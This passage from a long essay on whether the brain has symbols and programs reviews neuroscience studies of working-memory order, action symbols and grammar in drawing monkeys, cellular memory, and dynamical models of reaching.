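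The lists were also very short. The subspaces already overlap more by the third rank, and nobody knows whether the scheme could hold seven items. People may organise longer lists differently. In *2-D Neural Geometry Underpins Hierarchical Organization of Sequence in Human Working Memory*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that human working memory represents an item's place within a group separately from the group's place in the list.

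### Changing the order from outside

All these results come from recordings. The closest thing to a causal test is a much older study of the supplementary eye field, a frontal area involved in voluntary eye movements. Histed and Miller (2006, *Microstimulation of Frontal Cortex Can Reorder a Remembered Spatial Sequence*) passed weak electric currents into this area while two monkeys held two locations in memory. At 25 of 55 sites, the current made the monkeys more likely to look at the locations in one particular order. The monkeys still remembered the locations, and looked at a wrong place on fewer than 2% of trials with or without stimulation.

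This is good evidence that the brain can store the order separately from the items, as the tensor product requires. But the current favoured whichever order ended nearer to a certain region on the opposite side of the monkey's view, instead of always swapping first and second. This suggests that the stimulated area represents where a sequence ends rather than which item occupies each rank. A direct test of the rank subspaces would change the activity in the first-rank subspace from location 5 to location 2 and keep all other activity the same. If the theory is right, the monkey should then look at location 2 first and make the same second eye movement as before.

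## Monkeys that draw: neurons that behave like symbols

In the monkeys that reordered remembered locations, the neural code for a location changed with its rank in the sequence. No pattern of activity behaved like a letter, which stays the same in every word. Tian, Garzón Gupta and colleagues made the most direct search so far for such a pattern in *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex* (2026), by recording from monkeys as they drew. (Lucas Tian, the first author, is not the Tian of the swap experiment.) They report that one area of the frontal cortex contains "action symbols", reusable units of movement.

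### Three criteria for a neural symbol

Tian and colleagues argue that neural activity must have three properties to count as representing symbols. The first is invariance: the activity stays the same when details irrelevant to the task change, just as the word "circle" applies to circles of any size. The second is categorical structure: each symbol has its own distinct pattern, and the activity falls into one of these patterns even when the input changes smoothly. The third is recombination: a symbol's pattern recurs whenever the symbol is combined with others in new ways.

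Neuroscientists had already found much invariant activity, including activity for rules, actions and numbers. They had rarely checked whether this activity was also categorical, and had even less evidence of recombination. Most of their tasks gave animals no chance to show compositional generalization, which means solving a new problem by recombining parts already learned.

### Drawing with a personal repertoire

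Two macaques traced figures on a touchscreen with one finger. In each trial, a monkey held its finger on a button while it looked at a figure, usually for one or two seconds. After a tone it could start drawing, and its finger left a trail of black "ink". It then received juice, and the amount depended mostly on how closely the drawing matched the figure. The wait let the researchers record the monkey's plan before its hand moved.

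The monkeys first practised simple shapes, such as circles, arcs and L-shapes, drawing each in one stroke. Nobody taught them where to start or which direction to draw, so each monkey settled on its own way of drawing each shape. Schenkman (2026), in *Cortical area remixes macaques’ knowledge blocks to solve new problems*, compares these habits to personal handwriting. Because of these habits, the researchers could tell when a monkey was reusing its own strokes in a new figure and not just following the lines as any animal would.

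To test whether the monkeys' strokes were invariant to position and size, the team moved the shapes by up to 9.6 cm and made some of them 2.5 times as large as others. These changes alter which muscles a monkey uses and how strongly. The monkeys still drew strokes of the same form, even when starting from a different point would have saved effort.

To test for categories, the team made 20 sets of figures, each of which turned one practised shape into another through four or five intermediate steps. In one set, a U gradually closed into a circle. The researchers scored each drawing like this:

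alignment = d₁ / (d₁ + d₂)

Here d₁ is the drawing's average distance from the monkey's usual drawings of the first shape, and d₂ is its average distance from those of the second. A drawing at distance 0.1 from the monkey's U strokes and 0.4 from its circles scores 0.2, so it is much more like a U. As the U closed, the monkeys' scores stayed low and then jumped. If the monkeys had just traced what they saw, their scores would have risen evenly, as the scores of the figures themselves did. For a figure near the jump, the same monkey drew its U on some trials and its circle on others.

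The recombination test used "characters", figures made by joining two to six simple shapes. A character counted as new only the first time a monkey saw it. A stroke counted as a match if it fell within the range of variation that covered 97.5% of the monkey's repetitions of one of its practised strokes.

When the monkeys drew new characters, over 74% of each monkey's strokes matched its own repertoire, and under 21% matched the other monkey's. The team also built artificial repertoires by joining the first half of one practised stroke to the second half of another. Under 43% of strokes matched these, which is far below 74% but high enough to suggest that the matching rule was fairly lenient, partly because the team deliberately set generous thresholds for the artificial strokes. Up to a quarter of the strokes in new characters matched nothing in the monkey's repertoire.

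### Why the ventral premotor cortex stood out

The team recorded from eight areas of the frontal cortex at once, using 16 implanted arrays of 32 electrodes each. They picked up about 48 units per area, where a unit is a single neuron or a few that the electrode could not separate. To compare activity in two conditions, A and B, they calculated a "neural distance":

distance = D(A, B) − [D(A, A) + D(B, B)] / 2

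D(A, B) is the average difference between a trial of A and a trial of B. The other two terms are the average differences between repeated trials of the same condition, which come from noise. If circle trials differ from L trials by 0.6 on average, and repeats of either shape differ by 0.4, the distance is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A distance of zero means the two conditions differ no more than repeats do.

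In the ventral premotor cortex, an area towards the side of the frontal lobe involved in hand movements, this distance was large between different strokes and small between the same stroke at different locations. A linear decoder trained to identify the planned stroke at one location also worked at other locations. Activity there also varied little with the stroke's size.

For ambiguous figures, which were between two shapes, activity in this area moved towards one of two states while the monkey was still waiting. Even when the figure was the same, the activity moved towards one state on trials where the monkey then drew a U and towards the other on trials where it drew a circle. The two states took longer to separate for ambiguous figures than for clear ones, and the monkeys also took longer to react. Tian and colleagues suggest that the patterns for the two strokes compete until one wins.

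The area also passed the test of recombination, because its activity just before a stroke was similar whether the monkey drew that stroke as a single shape or as part of a character.

The other areas each fell short in at least one respect:

| Area | Activity during the task |
|---|---|
| Ventral premotor | Distinguished strokes regardless of place, size or type of figure |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal | Mostly reflected where the shape was |
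| Ventrolateral prefrontal | Responded quickly to the figure, but separated the two plans for ambiguous figures less well |
| Pre-supplementary motor (preSMA) | Differed between single shapes and characters |
| Supplementary motor and dorsal premotor | Mixed stroke with location as the hand reached for the figure |
| Primary motor | Showed little about the stroke during planning, and tracked finger velocity during drawing |
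| Frontal pole | Had no clear relation to the task |

The number of recorded neurons doesn't explain this result. In one monkey, the ventral premotor cortex had about 34 recorded units, fewer than any other area except the frontal pole. But the areas differ in degree, since several others also carried some information about strokes. The electrodes also covered only small patches of the frontal cortex, so the study can't rule out similar activity elsewhere in the brain.

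The ventral premotor cortex's connections make it a plausible place for action symbols. It receives information about objects and space, exchanges signals with the prefrontal cortex, and connects fairly directly to the muscles through the primary motor cortex and spinal cord. In Rockefeller University's *The neural basis of thought symbols identified for the first time*, Winrich Freiwald, who heads the laboratory, compares the area to a "mental typewriter". On this account, the ventral premotor cortex selects the key, and another area converts that selection into a drawn stroke.

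Many neuroscientists would have expected the symbols to be in the prefrontal cortex, which represents abstract rules and categories in many other experiments. Tian and colleagues think the task may explain the difference. In most experiments, an animal reports a choice with a simple movement, such as a glance to the left, but here success depended on the learned details of the movement.

### A symbol or a plan for a movement?

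An area that plans movements would naturally distinguish a U from a circle, so the team tried to rule out simpler explanations. When several shapes were on the screen, activity in the ventral premotor cortex reflected the stroke the monkey was going to draw first, even while its eyes were on a different shape, so the area wasn't just responding to what the monkey saw. The team also fitted a model that predicted activity from finger velocity, then tested it on a stroke it had not been fitted to. The model had some success in the primary motor cortex but failed in the ventral premotor cortex.

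The monkeys' drawings themselves fell into two kinds, so any area that planned the overall form of a stroke would show two kinds of activity, even if its code were continuous. This possibility is harder to exclude, because the velocity model counts against only one simple continuous code. The evidence for a category would be stronger if the drawings varied smoothly, for example from rounder to flatter circles, while the activity behind them stayed the same.

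Crow (2025) raised two further objections in a review of an earlier version for PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints. First, before measuring invariance, the researchers reduced the neural data to the directions in population activity that best separated the strokes. Crow pointed out that this could hide information about location and size that the same neurons carried in other directions.

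According to the published paper's methods section, the team averaged over locations or sizes when choosing these directions. The result therefore shows that the area contains a code for strokes that is largely independent of location, but not whether its neurons also encode location separately. If they do, the theory could still hold, because another brain area could read the stroke from the relevant directions and ignore the rest. The team also applied the same procedure to every area, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex still showed strong effects of location.

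Crow's other, more serious objection is that a monkey could draw one familiar piece of a character, look at what remained, draw another familiar piece, and continue until nothing was left. It would be performing a series of separate actions without combining them into a plan. The main neural comparison can't exclude this, because it used only activity from the half-second before the first stroke of each character. The patterns also recurred in a further analysis that included the later strokes, but this would be expected with or without such a plan.

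The training also encouraged the monkeys to divide characters into parts. When they practised characters, part of their score depended on using about as many strokes as there were component shapes and on placing the strokes over those shapes. The team dropped these factors for new test characters, but by then the monkeys had learned that drawing this way was rewarded. So Rockefeller University somewhat overstates the result in describing them as choosing to recombine symbols when they could simply have traced the lines. But each monkey still chose the form of its strokes, and the training can't explain why those strokes matched its own repertoire so much better than the other monkey's.

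Despite these objections, the patterns in the ventral premotor cortex come closer to being symbols than anything in the fly's compass or the monkeys' memory for locations. But they are symbols of a limited kind. The pattern for a circle seems to mean something like "draw a circle my way", and the monkey isn't known to use it as a concept of a circle in any other kind of thinking.

### A grammar for strokes

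Symbols are of little use without rules for combining them. *Neural representation of action grammar structure in primate frontal cortex* (2026), a preprint from the same laboratory, describes monkeys that learned an action grammar, which is a set of rules for the order of strokes. Their rule was AⁿBᵐCᵏ: draw every copy of shape A, then every copy of B, then every copy of C. For a figure with three circles, one dash and two chevrons, a monkey might draw the circles first, then the dash, then the chevrons. The number of copies varied from figure to figure, and no cue told the monkeys what to draw next.

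The monkeys followed the rule on their first attempt at new figures, including harder ones. *Neural Substrates of a Symbolic Action Grammar in Primate Frontal Cortex* (Tian, Garzón and colleagues, 2025) describes an example with a related rule, "repeat all circles, then all lines". The training figures had at most two circles or lines, but the monkeys could apply the rule to figures with up to four. They also learned to treat some pairs of shapes as a unit, such as a "lollipop" made of a line and a circle.

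The neural activity that reflected the grammar was strongest in the preSMA, the area whose activity had differed between single shapes and characters. This activity carried information about which shape the monkey was repeating, how far through the repeats it was, and the shape's role in the rule. Activity for the role "the shape that comes first" was partly independent of whether that shape was a circle or a dash. This resembles role-filler independence, one of Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' six marks of a language of thought.

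The preprint suggests that these signals may together implement something like a "for-loop", the instruction programmers use to repeat a step a set number of times:

| Step | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat n times: draw A |
| 2 | Repeat m times: draw B |
| 3 | Repeat k times: draw C |

A system running this loop would have to track how many repeats were left and switch shapes when the number reached zero. But the monkeys could have followed the rule without counting, because they were tracing a figure in front of them. They only needed to trace a circle if any remained, then a dash if any remained, and then a chevron. This works as well for four circles as for two, so success with longer figures doesn't show that the monkeys counted.

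The signal for position within the repeats is better evidence of a count, though it could mean either "second circle" or "one circle left". To separate the two, researchers can compare the second circle out of three with the second out of four. A count from the start would be the same in both cases, but a count of the circles left would differ. A drawing task in which the figure disappears before the monkey starts would be an even better test, because the monkey would have to remember the numbers.

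The behaviour answers part of Crow's objection. A monkey that picked any familiar piece at each step would not reliably draw all the circles before the dashes, so something must govern the order, even if only a fixed preference.

### A network that stores two counts

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *A neural circuit algorithm for action grammar*, used a recurrent neural network to study how neurons could hold two counts and use them in turn. This type of artificial network feeds its activity back into itself at each step. They trained it to produce one shape m times and then another n times, then examined how it did so.

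Before it starts, the network moves to a state that encodes m and n along two directions at right angles. In simplified form:

starting state = s₀ + m·a + n·b

Here s₀ is a fixed pattern of activity, and a and b are the two directions. Suppose the network has to draw three circles and two dashes. It starts three steps out along a and two steps out along b. As it draws the circles, its activity moves along a path specific to circles, and m determines how far it has to go. Because the directions are at right angles, this movement doesn't change the count of dashes.

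The activity then crosses to the path for dashes. Liu and colleagues found that the crossings run parallel for different values of n, so the activity arrives at a different point when the network has two dashes to draw than when it has four. The arrival point therefore preserves the number of dashes, and the activity moves along the second path from there until the network has drawn them all. To produce sequences longer than any in its training, the network starts further out along the same two directions.

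This explains explicitly how something like a for-loop could work in a network with no separate processor. Right angles keep items from interfering, much as they do in the rank subspaces that hold remembered locations. The counts are positions along a direction rather than digits, so they could be graded quantities that become less reliable as the numbers grow.

The monkey experiments inspired the network, but its connections came from training, and the brain may solve the task differently. Liu and colleagues present the separate directions for the two counts, the path for each shape and the parallel crossings as predictions that researchers can test in neurons. The crossings are probably the most informative, because many models would use different activity for circles and dashes, but fewer would preserve the second count in this way.

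### Tasks that share parts

A rather different experiment found reusable parts in the prefrontal cortex. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, worked in Timothy Buschman's laboratory at Princeton University. They trained two macaques to judge coloured shapes by looking at one of four targets. There were three tasks, and the second combined the judgement from the third with the movements from the first:

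| Task | Judgement | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, axis 1 | "Bunny" or "tee" | Look upper left or lower right |
| Colour, axis 1 | Green or red | Look upper left or lower right |
| Colour, axis 2 | Green or red | Look lower left or upper right |

If the brain builds tasks from parts, it should represent colour in the same way in both colour tasks. A decoder trained on prefrontal activity in one colour task could also read colour in the other, even though red and green required different eye movements in the two tasks. A decoder for eye movements trained on the shape task also worked on the colour task that used the same targets. In the middle task, information appeared first in the shared colour subspace and about 63 milliseconds later in the shared movement subspace. On each trial, the strength of the colour signal predicted the strength of the movement signal that followed, but only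 for the pair of targets in use.

The monkeys received no cue when the task changed, so they had to work out from their rewards which task applied. As they became surer that colour mattered, a decoder's accuracy at reading colour from the prefrontal cortex rose from 64% to 69%, while its accuracy for shape fell from 53% to 49%, about what guessing would give. The changes are small, but they suggest that the brain strengthens the part it needs and weakens the others.

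Tafazoli and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the brain keeps all its reusable parts in one place. The colour code generalised well in the prefrontal cortex but only weakly or not at all in the other areas they recorded. Tian and colleagues found activity representing drawing strokes in the ventral premotor cortex, which Tafazoli and colleagues didn't record. The location of a reusable part may depend on its function, as you would expect if different brain areas specialise in judgements and in skilled movements.

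Tafazoli and colleagues provide weaker evidence of compositional generalization than the drawing experiment does. Their monkeys had practised all three tasks for months, including the one that could have been assembled from parts of the others, so the experiment did not test them on a new combination. Tafazoli and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether shared parts speed up learning.

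### Loops and clauses

Freiwald told Schenkman that his team is beginning to see the kinds of components found in computer programs, "like loops and clauses, and elementary symbols", in different parts of the brain. The evidence for elementary symbols is fairly good, at least for drawing. A loop is a reasonable interpretation of activity in the preSMA, but an order of preference could explain the same behaviour.

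"Clauses" is the strongest claim. In human language, one clause can contain another. This is an example of recursion, in which a structure contains another of the same kind. The rule AⁿBᵐCᵏ doesn't require recursion, because a system can follow it by moving through three stages in a fixed order, and the number of copies at one stage doesn't constrain the number at another. A lollipop made of two shapes is a small step towards nested structure, but it has only one level. Tian and colleagues list recursive syntax among the properties that animal symbols may lack, so their results don't conflict much with Dehaene and colleagues' view that only humans have programs with repeats inside repeats.

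The evidence for action symbols also comes from only two monkeys, which is normal for this kind of research, and from strokes they learned through extensive training. Wild macaques don't draw, so the experiment is better evidence of what their brains can learn than of how they usually think. Freiwald went well beyond drawing when he told Rockefeller University that the discovery solves the problem of where symbols, "the basic units of thought", come from.

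All the neural evidence in the action-symbol study and in Tafazoli and colleagues' study comes from recordings, which can be a poor guide to what causes behaviour, as the experiments on motion perception showed. Tian and colleagues also cite evidence that damage to ventral premotor areas in people is associated with impaired knowledge of actions. This is the closest they come to causal evidence, but such damage is too coarse to test whether behaviour depends on a particular neural code.

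The theory of action symbols predicts that if researchers replaced the neural pattern for a U with the pattern for a circle while a monkey was waiting to draw, the monkey would draw a complete circle in its own style, at the place and size of the U on the screen. If it drew a distorted U instead, or a circle in the wrong place, the pattern would be more like part of a movement plan than a symbol.

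Nobody has yet shown how the preSMA and the ventral premotor cortex work together. The two areas are connected, and it would make sense for one to keep track of the rule while the other supplied the strokes, but Lucas Tian told Schenkman that the team still has to study the whole process of recombination. It is also unclear where the rule is stored. In Liu and colleagues' network, the activity holds the two counts, while the connections hold the procedure that uses them. The counts can change from one figure to the next, but the network would probably need more training to follow a rule such as "alternate circles and dashes". A computer could switch to that rule by loading a few new instructions into memory.

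## Whether the brain has a memory that a program could read and write

A machine can load new instructions only if it has a memory that its other parts can write to and read from. Randy Gallistel, a psychologist at Rutgers University, and Adam King argued in *Memory and the computational brain* (2009) that even insects need such a memory, and that neuroscientists have no plausible account of how neurons could provide one.

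### Storing where the food was

Suppose an ant finds food 30 metres east and 40 metres north of its nest. It has kept track of its position while walking, so it can store the place as two numbers, (30, 40), before it goes home. The next day it is searching somewhere else, at (50, 10), and finds nothing. To get to the food, it subtracts its current position from the stored one:

(30, 40) − (50, 10) = (−20, 30)

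The food is 20 metres west and 30 metres north.

The two numbers must last overnight, long after the activity that produced them has ended. The ant can't work out the answer in advance, because it doesn't know where it will be when it needs the food. It may also need them for something else, such as judging which of two food sites is closer. A computer solves this with addressable memory. Its processor writes a number at a labelled location, and any later calculation can use the label to fetch whatever is there. Gallistel and King conclude that brains must have something equivalent. The subspaces that hold locations in monkeys' frontal cortex would not be enough, because they rely on continuing activity and the monkeys had to remember for only a few seconds.

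Most neuroscientists think that long-term memories consist mainly of changes in the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons. On the usual account, a synapse gets stronger when the cells on both sides of it are active together. In *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram*, Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) object that a strong synapse makes one cell better at exciting another but doesn't stand for any quantity. A physical change stores a number only if it follows a code that allows the number to be recovered. In *The neurobiological bases for the computational theory of mind*, Gallistel (2018) accepts that if memories are synaptic strengths, the brain contains no physical symbols. Critics of the language of thought take this as a reason to give up symbols, but Gallistel argues for looking for memories elsewhere.

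Gallistel and colleagues also cite evidence that animals do arithmetic with remembered quantities. When a signal predicts a puff of air to the eye, the speed of learning depends on the average time between puffs divided by the time from signal to puff. If puffs come every 60 seconds and the signal precedes each by half a second, this ratio is 120. Doubling both times should leave the speed of learning unchanged. But a process can depend on a ratio without storing two numbers and dividing them, just as the balance point of a seesaw depends on the ratio of the two weights on it.

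### Could synapses hold the numbers?

The case against synapses is probably overstated. The review *challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010) calls much of Gallistel and King's argument a straw man, because most cognitive neuroscientists think the brain represents things. Piccinini objects that even if one kind of network can't explain an ability, it doesn't follow that the brain works like a computer, because another kind might explain it.

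The fly's vector arithmetic suggests one way that synapses could store the ant's numbers. Suppose the ant's brain represents its position as a wave of activity across a row of neurons. When the ant finds food, a "food cell" becomes active, and its synapse onto each neuron in the row takes on a strength that matches that neuron's activity. The next day, activating the food cell recreates the wave, and the brain subtracts the wave for the ant's current position:

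| Neuron's label | Strength stored at the food | Current position | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (east) | 30.0 | 50.0 | −20.0 |
| 45° | 49.5 | 42.4 | 7.1 |
| 90° (north) | 40.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| 135° | 7.1 | −28.3 | 35.4 |

The differences at 0° and 90° give the route, 20 metres west and 30 metres north. This scheme is hypothetical, but it needs only synapses that change in proportion to activity. The food cell works rather like an address.

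This memory is still much less flexible than a computer's. Each food site needs its own cell, and only circuits connected to this row of neurons can use the stored numbers. How much that matters depends on how many different calculations an ant does with them. Gallistel and King also consider a navigating network that stores numbers in loops of neurons that keep exciting one another. Such activity tends to drift, as the fly's heading bump does in the dark, so it seems a poor way to remember something overnight.

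### A cell that learns an interval

The best-known evidence for storage inside single cells comes from research on blinking. If a tone always comes a fixed time before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. The learned blink depends on Purkinje cells, neurons in the cerebellum. Those that control the eyelid normally fire about 40 to 80 times a second, which holds back the blink. After training, they pause at the right moment and the eye closes.

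Each Purkinje cell receives signals for stimuli such as the tone through about 200,000 parallel fibres, and a signal for the puff through a single climbing fibre. In the standard explanation, the parallel fibres supply the timing. Different fibres are active at different moments after the tone, and the synapses of those active when the puff arrives weaken. *A spiking network model for passage-of-time representation in the cerebellum* simulated this process with a puff half a second after the tone. Over repeated trials, the model cell's firing fell most around the time of the puff, although the cell itself could not measure time.

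Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, tested whether Purkinje cells need a timed input. They used ferrets whose cerebrum they had surgically disconnected, so that the animals could not regain consciousness. They replaced the tone with electrical pulses applied directly to the parallel fibres, usually 100 a second, and the puff with two short bursts to the climbing fibres. The pulses to the parallel fibres were evenly spaced, so nothing in them indicated how much time had passed.

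The cells still learned the timing. *A Purkinje cell Timing Mechanism* (Johansson, 2015) reports timed pauses in 23 cells trained with intervals of 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Before training, the pulses had either increased firing or left it unchanged. Afterwards, firing was lowest within the last 75 milliseconds before the bursts were due. Pulse trains lasting anywhere from 17.5 to 800 milliseconds triggered a pause at the learned time, so the length of the train made little difference. *Time Course of Classically Conditioned Purkinje Cell Response* (2011) had earlier found that just one or two impulses, delivered one stage upstream of the parallel fibres, could trigger the full response.

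Nearby inhibitory cells, a rival explanation for the timing, are unlikely to be its source. Gabazine, a drug that blocks their effect, left the pause largely intact, whereas blocking mGluR7, a receptor that responds to the parallel fibres, abolished it. However, the gabazine evidence comes mostly from cells trained by stimulating a forelimb, and from only a few trained through the parallel fibres.

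Another possibility is that the pulses also travelled backwards along the fibres and set off a timed pattern in other fibres that the electrodes had not stimulated. Gallistel and colleagues reply that the backward signals could reach cells that inhibit the source of the parallel fibres, but have no known route to excite the unstimulated ones. This is reasonable, but it depends on how fully we know the circuit. The field hasn't settled the question. *Absence of Parallel Fibre to Purkinje Cell LTD During Eyeblink Conditioning*, a study of 12 ferrets, did not find the lasting weakening of synapses that the standard explanation requires. But *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time*, a review that cites work up to 2024, still lists timed patterns in the parallel fibres alongside learning in Purkinje cells.

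### A timer or a stored number?

If the interval is stored inside the cell, the memory could take several forms. Johansson and Hesslow (2014), in *Theoretical considerations for understanding a Purkinje cell timing mechanism*, suggest that the cell has a limited set of proteins and selects the ones that make a chain of chemical reactions run at the right speed. Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues (2021), in *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses*, place the chemical memory in individual synapses, so a memory could be both chemical and synaptic.

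Gallistel and colleagues think the cell reads a stored number. They analysed individual trials and found that the start and end of the pause both depended on the learned interval, but varied almost independently from one trial to the next. They conclude that the cell reads the interval twice, once to start the pause and once to end it. However, two chemical processes whose speeds are adjusted separately could produce the same result.

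The experiment doesn't show that other neurons can read the Purkinje cell's interval and use it in a calculation. The cell may be like a kitchen timer, which stores a duration that nothing else in the kitchen can calculate with. The cells' learning is also unlike writing to a computer's memory. In one recording from a related experiment, the pause became evident only after about 250 trials, which would be far too slow for an ant storing the position of food. When Johansson retrained one cell from 200 to 350 milliseconds, it kept the first pause and developed a second near the end of the new interval. Writing a new number to a location in a computer's memory replaces the old one.

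Gallistel and colleagues describe a test that would settle whether the memory is stored inside the cell. Researchers would make the molecular change that is supposed to encode a certain interval, without any training, and see whether the cell pauses at the predicted time. They can't run this test until they find the molecule.

### RNA as a possible computer

RNA is an obvious candidate for such a memory because it is a chain of four kinds of unit, whose order can store information as the order of letters does. Some evidence suggests that molecules inside cells contribute to memory. Piccinini cites experiments in which researchers transferred a simple memory from one sea slug to another by transferring RNA. *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* cites findings in sea slugs and mammals that long-term memories don't always depend on lasting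 changes in synaptic strength.

*An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation* (Akhlaghpour, 2020) goes much further and proposes that cells contain a universal computer, one that can compute anything any other computer can. Such a computer must be able to add memory as it works. For example, a device with a fixed number of states can't check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long string are balanced, because it eventually runs out of states to count the open ones. Ordinary neural network models have this limitation. Theorists have designed networks that avoid it by storing information in the digits of a single variable, but the slightest error in their equations destroys the computation. RNA offers a simpler solution because a cell can add memory by making the RNA chain longer.

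The proposed computer uses combinatory logic, a mathematical system that computes by rearranging strings of symbols. Four rules are enough:

| Rule | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B x y z | x (y z) | Regroups |
| C | C x y z | x z y | Swaps |
| K | K x y | x | Deletes |
| W | W x y | x y y | Copies |

Rule C turns "loves", "John", "Mary" into "loves", "Mary", "John". In Akhlaghpour's most plausible model, enzymes carry out such rules by cutting and joining RNA at fixed positions near marker sequences. The RNA folds back on itself, which pairs each opening bracket with its closing one.

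Akhlaghpour calls this a proof of principle and says the natural computer has yet to be discovered. Piccinini replies that many things could be organised into a digital computer, so we can't conclude that RNA is organised that way just because it could be. Neurons also communicate mainly by spikes, so a cell would have to translate spikes into RNA and the results back into spikes. It also isn't clear that thinking requires a universal computer. A brain without outside help has only finite memory, so a device with a very large but fixed number of states could match its abilities.

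Piccinini doubts that synapses alone account for long-term memory. He suggests that molecules might record which genes a neuron should activate, or which other neurons it should connect to and how strongly. These molecules would help maintain or restore the brain's connections, which would still do the computing. He counts the psychologist Samuel Gershman's 2023 work on molecular memory among the research compatible with this view.

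### Looking for the parts of a computer

Piccinini's case against the classical language of thought, the version in which the brain encodes inner words digitally, is based on the parts that digital computing requires:

| Part | What it does in a computer | What Piccinini finds in brains |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Take a few fixed values, in a definite order | Spikes, whose rate and timing vary by degrees |
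| Clock | Tells the other parts when to read a signal | Only loose synchrony between neurons |
| Registers | Hold any kind of data at labelled locations | Networks that store, process and learn with the same connections |
| Processor | Fetches instructions in order and carries them out | No evidence of one |

A neuron either fires a spike or doesn't, and in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used this fact to model neurons as the logic gates of a computer. But three spikes in a row don't represent the binary number 111, because there are no fixed time slots in which a missing spike would count as 0. In the 1990s some researchers looked for a digital code in precise groups of three or four spikes that kept recurring, but the groups turned out to be statistical artefacts.

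A computer register can hold any kind of data, such as part of a song or part of a tax return, but a group of neurons can usually store only the kind of information that its connections supply. The brain also alters its connections while using them, whereas a conventional computer changes its stored program and runs it at separate times.

Piccinini concludes that neuroscience rules out every classical version, since even the weakest requires digits. It does not rule out the nonclassical version, in which graded activity has language-like structure. People speak and understand complex sentences, so some neural activity must reflect how sentences are built. Some thoughts also seem to depend on grammar, such as those that distinguish "I was" from "you are". Language models show that a system can process such structure without digital symbols, since they store information as continuous values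 and handle language far better than older symbolic systems did.

Piccinini's evidence is strong against stored programs but less decisive against digits. The voltage in a transistor also varies continuously, and engineers make it digital by treating a high voltage as 1 and a low one as 0. Piccinini accepts that groups of neurons could in principle work in a similar way, but says this would take precise placement, timing and control, for which there is no evidence. Activity in the ventral premotor cortex of the monkeys that draw may be a partial exception, because it moved towards one of two states even when the figure was ambiguous. But besides two reliable states, a digital code needs ordered strings of them.

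### Could the brain simulate a digital computer?

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that psychologists could study symbols without considering hardware. Two anonymous readers of Piccinini's essay defended a modern version of this view. A laptop can run a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer whose design may differ from the laptop's. In the readers' version, graded, noisy neurons might run a digital virtual machine in the same way.

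Piccinini answers that a virtual machine is a set of instructions and data in a computer's memory. Running one requires registers, addresses and a processor, so the proposal assumes the parts that neuroscientists have failed to find.

This works against the literal comparison, but the brain might still run short programs slowly and with effort, without using programs to see, walk or talk. Someone who does long division on paper follows a digital procedure, whatever kind of hardware the brain is. Piccinini himself notes that people can follow any instructions they can memorise until they run out of memory, and he allows that some neural systems may then approximate digital computation. People in the replay experiment did something similar when they worked through swaps and branches in their heads. Fodor made the much broader claim that ordinary thinking works this way.

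### A programming language made of vectors

Programs can also be written without digital symbols. In *Hey Pentti, We Did It!*, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025) built a version of the programming language Lisp in which every expression is a vector of continuous numbers. Lisp suits this because its programs are lists, and it builds every list out of pairs. For example, the instruction (add 2 3) is "add" paired with the list (2 3), which is 2 paired with the list (3).

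The basic operation joins two vectors, a and b, into a pair:

pair = L ⊗ a + R ⊗ b + φ

L and R are fixed vectors that mean "left" and "right", and φ marks the result as a compound. The system then scales the result to a standard magnitude. The formula resembles Smolensky's tensor product, but ⊗ here stands for circular convolution. The tensor product of two vectors of 512 numbers has 262,144 numbers, while their circular convolution still has 512, so a pair can contain other pairs without needing a larger vector.

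Extracting *a* from the pair gives only a noisy copy, so the system compares the copy with every vector in a "cleanup memory" and returns the closest match. With a few more operations, the language can express any computation, given enough memory. It can also take a list apart, change it and execute it as a program.

This shows that programs can consist of continuous vectors, so the brain could lack digits and still have programs in the strict sense. Piccinini concedes much of this, since he accepts that a universal computer needs neither a digital code nor separate parts for memory and processing. But something still has to store the instructions and carry them out.

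The vector Lisp provides no evidence that brains do this. It contains no model neurons, and its cleanup memory is an ordinary lookup table, which Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly describe as an embarrassment that researchers typically gloss over. An attractor network would be more like a brain, because its activity could settle from a noisy copy to the stored pattern. Older attractor networks store too few patterns. A newer type stores far more, but storing new patterns can disrupt old ones unless the network retrains on a backup of everything it has stored. This is a serious problem for the vector Lisp, which creates new vectors whenever a program runs. Piccinini adds that no known neural circuit performs circular convolution.

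Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly suggest another reason to expect programs in the brain. They argue that if people can solve problems of every kind, some of their mental representations must be interpretable as programs. But they also say that most people don't perform arbitrary computations in daily life, and being interpretable as a program is a weak requirement that even a pocket calculator meets.

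## Reaching movements: the brain as a dynamical system

Many neuroscientists doubt that programs are the right thing to look for in the brain. They treat it as a dynamical system, one whose present state, together with any outside influences, determines how it changes next. For example, a pendulum's position and speed determine its position and speed a moment later, and we can explain its motion without looking for instructions inside it. The best-known example in the brain is how activity in the motor cortex, which helps control the muscles, changes as a monkey reaches for a target.

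### From a code to a changing state

Neuroscientists first read the motor cortex as a code. In 1968 Edward Evarts related the firing of its neurons to the force a monkey exerted. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues described neurons that each fire most for reaches in one preferred direction:

firing rate = baseline + gain × cos(reach direction − preferred direction)

If you draw an arrow in each neuron's preferred direction, and make it longer the more the neuron fires, the sum of the arrows points roughly where the hand is going. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* notes that brain-computer interfaces have used codes of this kind to move prosthetic limbs.

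But single neurons fit the code poorly. Their firing often rises and falls several times during one reach, and a neuron's preferred direction while the monkey prepares to move is almost unrelated to its preferred direction during the movement. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, contrasted two ways to explain such activity:

code: r(t) = f(direction, speed, force, …)

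dynamical system: dr/dt = f(r(t)) + u(t)

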